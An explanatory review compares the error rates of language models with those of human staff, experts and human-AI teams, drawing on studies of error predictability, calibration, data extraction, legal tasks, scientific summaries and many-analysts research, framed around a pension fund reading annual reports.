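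Evans also says the tool could save an expert a couple of days on a 20-page report, because the expert could fix the mistakes. He compares AI to "infinite interns", whose work needs checking by someone who knows the subject. A reader without that knowledge couldn't correct the errors in the same table.

### Early evidence on predictability

Two studies from 2024 tested whether people can anticipate a model's errors. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and graded the questions by how hard people would expect them to be. The models made more errors on harder questions, so their mistakes were less random than Schneier and Sanders suggest.

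However, the models were reliable at almost no level of difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% right even at the easiest level, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Newer models also declined to answer less often, and in many of those cases they gave plausible wrong answers instead. When people checked the outputs, they often accepted wrong answers as correct. The main exceptions were easy additions and many of the anagrams, where an answer is simple to verify. Most of these people were not experts. The study's error rates are also out of date, because it did not include models that reason at length or use outside tools.

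In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. They imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user correctly concludes that the first model can only do arithmetic and uses it for nothing else. After seeing the second model solve a hard calculus problem, the user trusts it with all of mathematics. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question, but it makes more errors in use because the user gives it questions it can't answer.

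To see whether this happens with real models, they collected 18,972 examples in which people estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and revised their estimate. They trained a small language model to predict these revisions and compared the predicted beliefs with eight models' actual answers.

If a user was willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, people's expectations matched GPT-4 best of the eight models, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. If the user required 99% confidence because mistakes mattered more, GPT-4 scored lowest. But the eight scores then ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, which is weak evidence that GPT-4 was the worst. There is stronger evidence that GPT-4 lost the large advantage it had at the lower threshold.

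### Whether model errors have become more predictable

Since then, researchers have become better at predicting which questions a model will get wrong. In a 2025 study, which *Nature* published in 2026, Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge a question requires. They then trained a simple statistical program to predict from these ratings whether each of 15 models would answer a question correctly.

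The study measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average was 0.84 for questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. These results make it unlikely that errors come at random. The predictions were less useful for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study. Their AUROC for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. An employer's work probably resembles a new benchmark more than a familiar task.

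*PredictaBoard* (2025) proposes making the predictability of a model's errors a standard part of testing, by ranking each model together with a program that predicts its errors. A slightly less accurate model could then rank above a more accurate one if users knew better when to rely on it.

A user could also ask the model how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues tested this with models released up to mid-2026. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning they succeeded on about 80% of the tasks where they gave 80% confidence. This is some evidence against Quattrociocchi's claim that a model cannot know when it is hallucinating, at least if "know" means estimating its own accuracy usefully.

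But calibration alone doesn't identify the errors. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives 90% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help in choosing what to check. The newer models had become better at separating successes from failures on simulated customer service, but not on a test of general research tasks, where some of the most recent models were worse. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

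Predicting which run will fail is harder than predicting which task is difficult. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) attributes many failures to run-to-run variation rather than a lack of ability. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that a good AUROC can hide poor prediction of individual runs. Suppose a model fails 90% of its runs on one task and 10% of the same number of runs on another. A program that ranks runs only by which task is harder would have an AUROC of 0.90, although it couldn't distinguish a good run from a bad one on either task. It would help a manager decide which work to give the model, but not which finished reports to recheck.

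Longer tasks may make this worse. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question and separated the models' consistent error from error that varied between runs. The varying share increased as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Within one family of models, larger versions erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Larger versions still made fewer errors overall. A manager can catch some of the varying errors by running the model again and comparing the answers.

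### How well employers know their experts

The argument for known experts assumes that employers know the experts, but often they know only the experts' credentials, which can be weak evidence of expertise. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the expertise of many mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite the profession's emphasis on qualifications. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, casts doubt more generally on whether laypeople can reliably reach a justified judgment by assessing experts who disagree.

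Track records would be better, but most experts don't have one that anybody has scored. Goldman admits that a layperson can only occasionally find out an expert's record, and that a juror has no chance to during a trial. Some forecasters are an exception because they make dated predictions that others later mark as right or wrong. Analysts with a scored record, such as 10 errors in 500 checked reports, are much less common. Most managers remember a few conspicuous successes and failures but don't know how many errors went unnoticed.

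A model is easier to test than a person. The fund could run one version on 5,000 old reports before using it, as in the last row of the table, while an analyst might need years to read that many. The results would also apply to every copy of that version, so several funds could share the cost of testing. A critic who accepts track records as a reason to trust people has no obvious reason to reject a model's track record.

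The long test has its own drawbacks. Someone has to establish the right answer for each of the 5,000 reports, and if those answers were in the model's training data, the test will understate its error rate. The reports must also resemble future work, because a low error rate on manufacturers' accounts is little evidence of a low one on banks'. Since every copy of the model has the same weaknesses, an error the test misses could appear in every fund that uses it. The fund would also need a contract that keeps the tested version available, because the developer's next update could make the 5,000 checked reports no better as evidence than 500.

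## The case against ranking people and models at all

People who want to compare models with ordinary staff and people who want to compare them with known experts both expect the comparison to produce a ranking. Suppose the pension fund's model gets 3% of the debt figures wrong and its analysts get 4% wrong. Some critics would accept both numbers but deny that the model is better at reading accounts, because a test's format can hide what the model or the analysts can do. Others would point out that the analysts and the model will probably work together, and that neither number is their combined error rate.

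### What an error reveals about ability

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a person or system knows, and performance, which is what they do when a situation calls for that knowledge. Counting errors doesn't separate slips in performance from gaps in competence. For example, a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has slipped but knows the past tense of "swim", while someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

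Firestone's main examples come from image recognition. Some patterns of visual noise look meaningless to people, yet image-recognition networks confidently label them as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks had to pick from a fixed list of labels and could not answer that the picture showed nothing in particular. Firestone and a co-author put people under the same constraint, showing them each image with the network's label and one or more random labels. People chose the network's label more often than chance, so the restricted choice of answers explained at least part of the difference between people and the networks.

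The answer format can also make a language model look less capable than it is. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) cite a public leaderboard that required single-letter answers, on which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got only 48% of high-school mathematics questions right. When Chang and colleagues let GPT-4o write out its answer, it did well on questions from the same set.

Firestone still supports comparing humans and machines. Researchers can give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or give each side the version of the task that suits it. Any gap that remains is better evidence of a real difference. For example, people can easily judge whether two shapes are the same, but nine image networks trained on the problem stayed at or near chance, even though they chose between the same two answers as people.

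The distinction matters even to an employer who pays for performance, because the manager has to decide what to do about the errors. If the fund gives its model blurry scans, the wrong figures end up in its records however well the model reads clean files, but better scans would fix that problem. A model that can't tell a lease from a loan would need replacing.

### Idealised people and unchecked answers

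In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) argues that critics often measure machines against an inflated picture of human thought, drawn from introspection and tradition rather than experiments. He calls this bias "anthropofabulation". Animal researchers had made a similar mistake when they compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees tested by strangers from behind Plexiglas.

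Buckner answers the criticism that nobody can see why a neural network made a decision, and that any explanation it gives may not be the real cause. He points to experiments on "choice blindness", in which researchers ask people to choose between options, distract them, and then hand them an option they did not choose. Most people readily explain why they picked it, often without noticing the switch. Schneier and Sanders's warning that a model can give plausible explanations for its errors therefore also applies to people.

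Buckner wrote about networks that recognise images and play games. He expects the same bias to affect judgments of language models but leaves them for separate treatment. He also accepts that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people. If the fund's analysts make up reasons for their figures, that does not justify buying a model that does the same. The way to correct an idealised standard is to measure what people actually do, so Buckner's argument supports human baselines more than it undermines them.

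Measuring people can also expose faults in the reference answers. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 items from each of ten benchmarks, mostly about social situations, morality and humour, and asked 240 people recruited online to rate the possible answers from 1 to 100. On average, only 63.5% of participants agreed with the benchmark's answer to an item, and on 80 of the 300 items fewer than half did. One benchmark classed the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but most participants found it more supportive than not.

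A model that reproduced these answers perfectly would score 100%, compared with about 64% for the average participant. Its developer could call it superhuman at social reasoning, even though its answers would differ from most people's on more than a quarter of the items.

The benchmarks also don't account for variation among people or shades of opinion. About 58% of the ratings fell between 20 and 80, while most official answers were at one end of the scale or the other. A revised version of the study, with nine benchmarks, also asked participants how confident they were, and they were often confident in their middling ratings. A rating of 60 could therefore mean "fairly supportive" rather than "I don't know". Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the distribution of a model's answers with that of people's answers, instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

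They recommend this for systems that are supposed to think or interact like people, and exclude tasks such as weather forecasting and research-level mathematics. The recommendation would make little sense for the debt figures either, because if 36% of readers disagreed with the audited balance sheet, they would have misread it. The approach would suit a fund that asked its model whether a chief executive's letter sounded worried, since careful readers could reasonably disagree.

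### Testing people and models together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to the convention of treating a problem as solved once an AI system alone beats a human baseline. They think benchmarks influence what developers build, so tests of solo performance encourage systems that replace workers instead of making them more productive. They expect this to hold down wages and increase inequality. Such tests also mostly reward confident answers and give developers little reason to build a model that asks a useful question or admits uncertainty.

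They also cite a study in which making a model more accurate could leave its user worse off, because people found it harder to predict when a more complex model would be wrong. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan imagine a user with the same problem, who trusted the better of two models with questions it couldn't answer.

Kulveit and colleagues propose a first test using real issues, such as bug reports, from open-source projects on GitHub. The test would compare four conditions: a person alone, a model alone, a person and a model working at the same time, and the two taking turns. Researchers would measure how many issues were resolved in each condition, how long the work took, how good the code was, and whether people accepted the model's good suggestions and overrode its bad ones. They would also have people solve problems without help before and after the session to see whether working with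 the model had changed their skill, since a team might make few errors now while its human member gradually loses the ability to catch them.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call such tests "centaur evaluations". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's website for the project expresses a team's performance as *Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is the model's budget of tokens or computing power and *L* is the minutes of human time. People alone score *f*(0, *L*), and the model alone *f*(*K*, 0). The derivative ∂*f*/∂*L* gives the value of one more minute of human time.

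The invented numbers below apply this to the fund's 200 reports.

| Who reads the reports | Analysts' time | Wrong figures |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 100 hours | 8 |
| Model alone | None | 6 |
| Model, with analysts checking the doubtful figures | 10 hours | 3 |
| Model, with analysts checking every figure | 100 hours | 2 |

The third row shows that ten hours of the analysts' time would halve the model's errors, and the fourth shows that another 90 hours would remove only one more error. A manager who saw only the first two rows might stop using the analysts.

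Both groups have so far published a proposal but no results, and the Stanford lab says its evaluations are still in preparation. *ChatBench* comes close to what both groups want. Chang and colleagues took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and morality and recorded how people did alone, how two models did alone, and how people did when they could chat with one of the models.

With free-text answers, GPT-4o alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if people had first tried the question themselves. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was only about 0.45. Users sometimes lowered their scores by leaving out information the model needed. They also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more of them. The users were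 online workers, and specialists might well have shown a different pattern. Still, the result is good evidence that ranking models by how they perform alone can mislead someone choosing a model for staff to use.

### Why employers still need separate error rates

An employer or regulator deciding whether a model may work unsupervised can't rely on a team's results, because these also depend on how well people catch the model's errors. Suppose a model has an error rate *e*. A checker catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly changes a share *w* of its correct answers. The final error rate is then

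*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Two hypothetical funds each use a model and a checker that never makes a correct answer wrong. The first fund's model gets 10% of figures wrong, and its checker catches 80% of the errors. The second fund's model gets 4% wrong, and its checker catches half. Both teams end up with an error rate of 2%, so they would score the same on a test of model and checker together. Without the checkers, the first model would make two and a half times as many errors as the second.

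The formula also shows how a checker can make a good model's answers worse. A checker who catches half of the errors but wrongly changes 2% of the correct answers would reduce a 10% error rate to 6.8%. If the model improves and its error rate falls to 2%, the same checker raises it to about 3%. Checking helps only while the model's error rate is above *w*/(*c* + *w*), which is about 3.8% here.

Experiments have found a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reviewed studies that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the review's results from 106 experiments. The effect of combining the two depended on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance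 by 0.54 standard deviations. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes an example from the review in which people were 55% accurate alone, the AI was 73% accurate alone, and together they were 69% accurate. A trial without the AI-alone condition would have shown a gain of 14 points, but not that adding the person made the AI's results worse.

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were older classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone.

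These averages cover speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and results varied widely between studies. AI agents did nearly all of the new review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Comparing a team with its higher-scoring member is also slightly unfair to the team, because the higher of two scores is more likely to have been lucky. Still, the two reviews agree, which makes it hard to assume that adding a human checker always reduces errors.

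Human-AI teams can outperform both of their members, and in *AutoAnalysis* they did better when people and AI divided the work. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that included both people and AI were more accurate than people or AI alone. People and AI made different errors, which partly cancelled out. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) models such teams mathematically, using each side's accuracy, the correlation between their errors and how well each side's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Using the model requires testing the person and the AI separately first.

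The people who propose team tests largely accept that solo tests are useful. Kulveit and colleagues say that self-driving cars need rigorous testing on their own, and they would keep solo tests as a cheap first stage, followed by tests with simulated users and then with real ones. The Stanford formula includes results for people alone and for the model alone. These researchers object to treating the solo ranking as the only result worth having, and that position is easier to defend than a refusal to rank at all.

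### Which objections would survive a better test

The fund could meet several of these objections by improving its test. It could let the model answer in the format it would use at work, and give the model and the analysts the same instructions and practice. It could measure how its own analysts perform instead of assuming ideal performance, and also test them working with the model. For questions on which competent readers disagree, it could report the spread of answers, though it would then have no error rate to use for ranking.

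Part of Firestone's objection would remain, because one of his remedies, giving each side the material in the form that suits it, conflicts with giving both the same information. If the analysts read printed reports and the model gets clean data files, they are no longer doing the same task. If both get the same scans, the model's errors may come from the scans rather than from any weakness in accounting. The fund should choose whichever test is closer to how it will use the model, and accept that the result may not show what the model could do elsewhere.

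Kulveit and colleagues' economic objection would also still apply to a fair test. If the model clearly beat the analysts, the fund would have a better reason to replace them, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Their argument depends on benchmarks really influencing what developers build, and they acknowledge that economists have seldom studied that influence. Even if they are right about it, this is a reason to run other tests as well, and it does not make the measured error rates less accurate.

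## Errors in reading and summarising the same documents

The fund's debt exercise is a reading task, because everything the analysts and the model need is in the annual reports. Reading tests come closest to giving people and models equal information, because researchers can give both the same text and instructions, whereas a statistical analysis also requires choices that the data don't settle. In a widely reported test from early 2024, people easily outperformed a model. In several later tests, models made fewer errors than people, although some of those models also overstated scientific findings far more than expert summarisers did.

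### The Australian regulator's trial

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, hired Amazon Web Services to test how well a language model could summarise public submissions. The trial took place between 15 January and 16 February 2024, according to ASIC's account, quoted by interest.co.nz. Amazon tried several models and chose Meta's Llama2-70B. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the model had to summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. It also had to pick out mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page numbers and context. Ten ASIC staff did the same task, and Riotact (2024) reports that they had the same instructions.

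Reviewers then scored the summaries without knowing which came from the model. According to Futurism, the staff scored 81% in total and the model scored 47%. These are marks on a scoring scheme rather than error rates, so 47% does not mean that 53% of the model's statements were false. The reviewers found wrong information, missing nuance, misplaced context and overlooked emphases in the model's summaries.

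Llama2-70B was well behind the best model of its day. It scored about 69% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while GPT-4, which OpenAI had released ten months before the trial, scored about 86%. Llama 2 could also take in only about 4,000 tokens at once, so unlike the staff, it could not read a long submission whole. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* adds that the team had little time to optimise the model. Amazon's report, as quoted by Information Age, warned that other promising models had come out during the trial and might perform differently. The result gave ASIC a good reason not to use that model in 2024, but it is very weak evidence about a model released in 2026.

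### Extracting data from medical papers

A systematic review gathers the studies on a medical question and combines their results. Someone has to copy the number of patients, the treatment and the outcomes out of each paper, much as the fund's analysts copy debt figures out of annual reports. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites a methodological review in which the typical error rate for one person doing this alone ranged from 15% to over 40%.

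Two studies tested people and language models on the same papers. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2026) compared graduate-level researchers with otto-SR, a system of language models that carries out the steps of a systematic review. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) used six ongoing reviews to compare the usual human process with one in which a version of Claude extracted the data and a person checked it.

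| | Material | Error rate, people | Error rate, with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao | 4,495 data points from 495 papers | 20.3% | 6.9% (no human check) |
| Gartlehner and colleagues | 9,341 data points from 63 papers | 11.0% | 9.0% (with a human check) |

Both studies used blinded adjudication to establish the reference answers, which is fairer than treating the human answers as correct. But the human error rate in Cao's study was almost twice that in Gartlehner and colleagues' study. If Cao's researchers had been as accurate as Gartlehner's, otto-SR's lead would have been 4 points instead of 13. The papers and questions differed, so it is hard to know whether Cao's researchers were less careful or had a harder job.

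In the other study, people using Claude had only a small lead, and the rates of major errors were nearly the same, at 2.5% with Claude and 2.7% without. The clearer benefit was a median saving of 41 minutes per paper. Gartlehner and colleagues used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all old models now. Their main comparison also does not measure Claude's error rate on its own, because a person had already corrected some of its mistakes.

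Newer models have not always scored better. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* tested four models on papers about AI in brain imaging, and the share of answers that exactly matched the reference ranged from 46.5% for GPT-5.2 to 56.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. The paper cautions against comparing these scores with earlier ones, because the earlier studies mostly asked for clearly stated values in predictable places. Exact matching can also count a correct answer as wrong because it is worded differently from the reference.

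Other recent studies could not have shown a model beating people, because they scored models against people's answers. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on orthopaedic research. For the reference answers, two medical students extracted the data separately and settled their differences, and a surgery resident checked the result.

*OpenExtract* (2026) gives the best evidence here in favour of human analysts. It measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two researchers scored 0.925 with each other, but the first scored 0.763 with DeepSeek and 0.784 with the larger of two Qwen models. However, the researchers had discussed how to interpret the questions, and the models' instructions did not fully capture those discussions. The results also cover just 150 data points from ten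 papers, and many of the questions had no single right answer.

### Lawyers and legal software

In February 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published a comparison of four of them with lawyers. Eight law firms supplied more than 500 questions, along with documents, ideal answers and lists of the points a correct answer should contain. Cognia Law, a legal services company, found independent lawyers of average ability with the right skills for the tasks. The lawyers received the same instructions and documents as the AI products and had two weeks to answer. They believed they were doing ordinary work for a client, so they had no special reason to try harder than usual.

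| Task | Lawyers' score | Best AI product's score |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1% | 94.8% |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% |
| Extracting data | 71.1% | 75.1% |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Researching company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% |
| Reviewing contract changes | 79.7% | 65.0% |

The last column overstates how well a law firm could expect the software to perform, because the firm has to choose a product before it knows which will do best. On data extraction, two of the four products scored below the lawyers, and the best product's lead was within the margins of error. Suppliers could also withdraw a product from any task before publication, and three did so for at least one task. Vals AI has a customer relationship with at least one participant.

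A language model marked the answers, checking each required point separately, because marking by hand would have taken one person more than 400 hours. This method favours long answers because they have more chances to include a required point. A lawyer who summarises a contract in five sentences may lose marks for leaving out points that the client doesn't need.

Vals AI's October 2025 *VLAIR* report on legal research used stronger graders and probably stronger lawyers. A US law firm supplied lawyers experienced in legal research, and at least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it. On 200 questions, the lawyers scored 69%, while ChatGPT and three specialised legal products scored between 74% and 78%. However, the participants had to find their own sources, so the study did not test how well they read the same documents.

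Some of the report's details don't fit its totals. According to the report, the AI products led by an average of 31 points on 75% of the questions, and the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. Those figures imply an overall AI lead of at least 21 points, but the published totals differ by only 5 to 9. The lawyers had fewer answers that scored zero, so a firm that worries most about completely useless answers might prefer them despite their lower average. Vals AI thinks the lawyers' answers were often correct but too brief to earn full marks.

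### Overstatement in scientific summaries

A summary can contain no invented facts and still claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals, collecting 4,900 summaries. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

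- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It used the present tense, so that "the drug reduced pain" became "the drug reduces pain".
- It recommended an action, such as prescribing the drug.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When models were simply asked to summarise the abstracts, the number of summaries with such a conclusion was 89 for LLaMA 3.3, 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek, 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 for the older Claude 2. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies often increased the number. DeepSeek's rose to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's to 80, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24.

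Peters and Chin-Yee took their human baseline from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of medical research, using its expert-written summaries of the same 100 articles. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

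An odds ratio of 4.85 means that the models overgeneralised more often than the experts, but less than 4.85 times as often. Odds are the number of cases with a generalised conclusion divided by the number without one, and they grow much faster than the share when an outcome is common. LLaMA 3.3's odds ratio on abstracts was about 39, but 89% of its summaries had generalised conclusions compared with 20% of the originals, a less than fivefold difference. If 20% of the experts' summaries had been generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply about 55% for the models.

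The comparison with experts also left out the Claude models, which had overgeneralised least on the abstracts. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 400 of the 600 article summaries, and ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote 100 each. The result is strong evidence about those models but not about language models in general. All three predate 2026, but the newer two, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised more than GPT-4 Turbo.

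The *Journal Watch* summaries are written by known experts, so they provide the kind of baseline that critics of comparisons with random people would want. They are a less suitable baseline for a reader who would otherwise rely on a newspaper. PsyPost notes that the expert summaries may differ from those written for the public, and Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier studies in which scientists and science reporters also often exaggerated findings.

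Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether conclusions went beyond the original, not whether other evidence justified the broader ones. A present-tense sentence about a well-established drug may be true and useful to a patient. But someone who asks only for a summary of one trial should be able to tell how far that trial's findings went.

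### Omission, invention and wrong attribution

People and models both often omit information, and neither consistently omits more. Missed items were the most frequent error in both processes that Gartlehner and colleagues compared. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the longer account of otto-SR, also covers the earlier step of selecting relevant papers. Across 32,357 citations, people missed 18.3% of the papers that belonged in the reviews, while otto-SR missed 3.3%. People wrongly kept 1.9% of the irrelevant papers and otto-SR kept 2.1%. These rates treat the original reviewers' choices as correct, although those reviewers may also have overlooked relevant papers.

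Other tests show models leaving out more. In the Shiyan hospital study, omissions accounted for most of the gap between the models and the physicians. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that the models it tested were usually right about what they extracted but missed key information. Instructions written for the task raised the share of information they found by up to 15%. Vals AI asked for every disclaimer of warranties in a document that had three, and no product found all three. A model given a precise list of what to look for may therefore compare much better with people than one that has to select the important information itself.

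Models probably invent information more often than people do, but the evidence is one-sided because researchers seldom count people's inventions. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues found seven invented items, or 4% of the extracted data, in the output of ChatGPT and a research tool called Elicit (*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*). *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports that 5.2% of the model's answers were completely false. False answers were more frequent when the source paper did not report the item. A careful person would usually leave that cell blank, so a reviewer could start by rechecking the items that papers often omit.

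Wrong attribution means assigning a true statement or figure to the wrong source, person or group, such as recording the placebo group's result as the drug's. None of these studies counts such errors separately for models and people. The closest measure is Vals AI's score for whether legal answers cited relevant and valid sources, on which all four AI products beat the lawyers. But Vals AI also mentions more than 370 reported cases in which practitioners used AI to prepare court submissions that contained invented citations or faulty legal analysis. These cases show that many lawyers failed to check the software's output, but they don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many submissions involved AI.

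### Error rates with no human baseline

Some of the most alarming figures come from tests that included no people. In September 2026 Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advisers, published a test of chatbots on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that 17 current models, run five times on each question, failed an average of 57% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did best, failing 39% of the time. On the hardest questions the average failure rate was 88%.

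Saturn passed an answer only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so the failure rate depends heavily on how many points each answer needed. Suppose every answer needed ten points and a model had an independent 92% chance of getting each one right. It would pass 0.92¹⁰, or 43%, of the questions, the same as Saturn's average. An adviser with a 95% chance on each point would pass 60%, but one with a 90% chance would pass only 35%, less than the chatbots. We can't tell from Saturn's figure which of these advisers is more like a real one.

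Most of the failures were also omissions rather than false statements. Of the failed answers, 37.1% were incomplete and another 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% and out-of-date guidance for 2.3%. If each failed answer counted under one heading, about 3.5% of all answers failed because of an invented rule. An invented tax rule could still cost someone a lot of money, and the chatbots gave wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones. Someone with no adviser or other source of help has good reason to worry about the 57% failure rate, but it is not evidence that the chatbots are worse than advisers.

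A benchmark from the University of St. Gallen is closer to the pension fund's problem. Jan Spörer, a doctoral student, wrote 2,878 questions and answers about 480 annual reports that had not been in the models' training data. The models interpreted information well but were poor at finding it. This result could help the fund decide to give a model the right pages instead of the whole report, but it doesn't show whether the fund's analysts are better than the models at finding a lease in a footnote.

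A model's summary can also change a decision without containing a false statement. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of calls with investors, all from large US companies. GPT-5.4-mini shortened each document to less than 5% of its length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the company's outlook for investors was positive, neutral or negative.

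The models reached a different judgment from the summary than from the original for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. When they simply reread the original, their judgment changed for 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls, so most of the effect came from the summaries. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in their summaries. When Lee and colleagues put the missing context back, 37% of the changed judgments returned to the original one. Adding the same number of random or routine facts reversed only 16% to 19%.

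The study did not include summaries of the same length by human analysts, who would also have to cut most of the caveats, so it can't show whether models distort decisions more than people do. The changed judgments were not necessarily wrong, because they were compared with what a model concluded from the full text, which could itself be a bad forecast.

Some evidence suggests that the lost context mattered. Lee and colleagues compared a commercial forecasting product's predictions with companies' later share returns. Predictions based on ordinary summaries were less accurate than those based on the full documents. When an AI agent checked competing summaries against the original, the resulting predictions did 8.3% better than those from the full documents on the researchers' measure. Good summaries can therefore help a forecaster, and the fund would be wrong to conclude that every AI summary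 makes decisions worse.

### Results that would move each side

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a plan for a study that would supply part of the missing evidence but has no results yet. One team of two people will extract and check data from 100 trials of treatments for children. Another team will do the same, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 making the first extraction. Where the teams disagree, a senior researcher will grade each error by severity without knowing which team made it. The study will not count mistakes that both teams make.

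People who compare models with the staff who do the work should change their minds about using a model if it makes more major errors than those staff on the same documents. The test would need to use a current model under the conditions of the job.

People who trust only known experts would have to soften their position if one unchanged version of a model made fewer major errors than the organisation's best human extractor over several thousand items. The extractor's accuracy should already have been scored, and the test should include many papers that don't report the requested figure, since models are prone to inventing one. If the model did worse than the extractor mainly on those papers, the critics would have a much stronger argument than one based on its average error rate.

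Testing models and analysts separately and then together could settle the question for people who object to ranking them. If the side that made fewer errors alone also produced the fewest errors after checking, across many kinds of document, a simple ranking would be enough to choose between them.

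## Errors in analysing the same data

Statistical work is often harder to check than a debt figure copied from a balance sheet, which is either right or wrong. If the pension fund wanted to know whether its retirement-planning course makes members save more, its analysts would have to decide which members to compare, which differences between them to adjust for, and how to treat a few people with enormous savings. Competent analysts could make different choices and get different answers from the same records.

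Many-analysts studies give independent teams the same data and the same question to see how much their results differ. In a 2018 study, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, almost three times the odds (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, *ForkSCOPE*, 2026). In a 2022 study of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, 73 teams produced estimates from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers recorded the teams' analytical decisions, but 95.2% of the variation in results remained unexplained.

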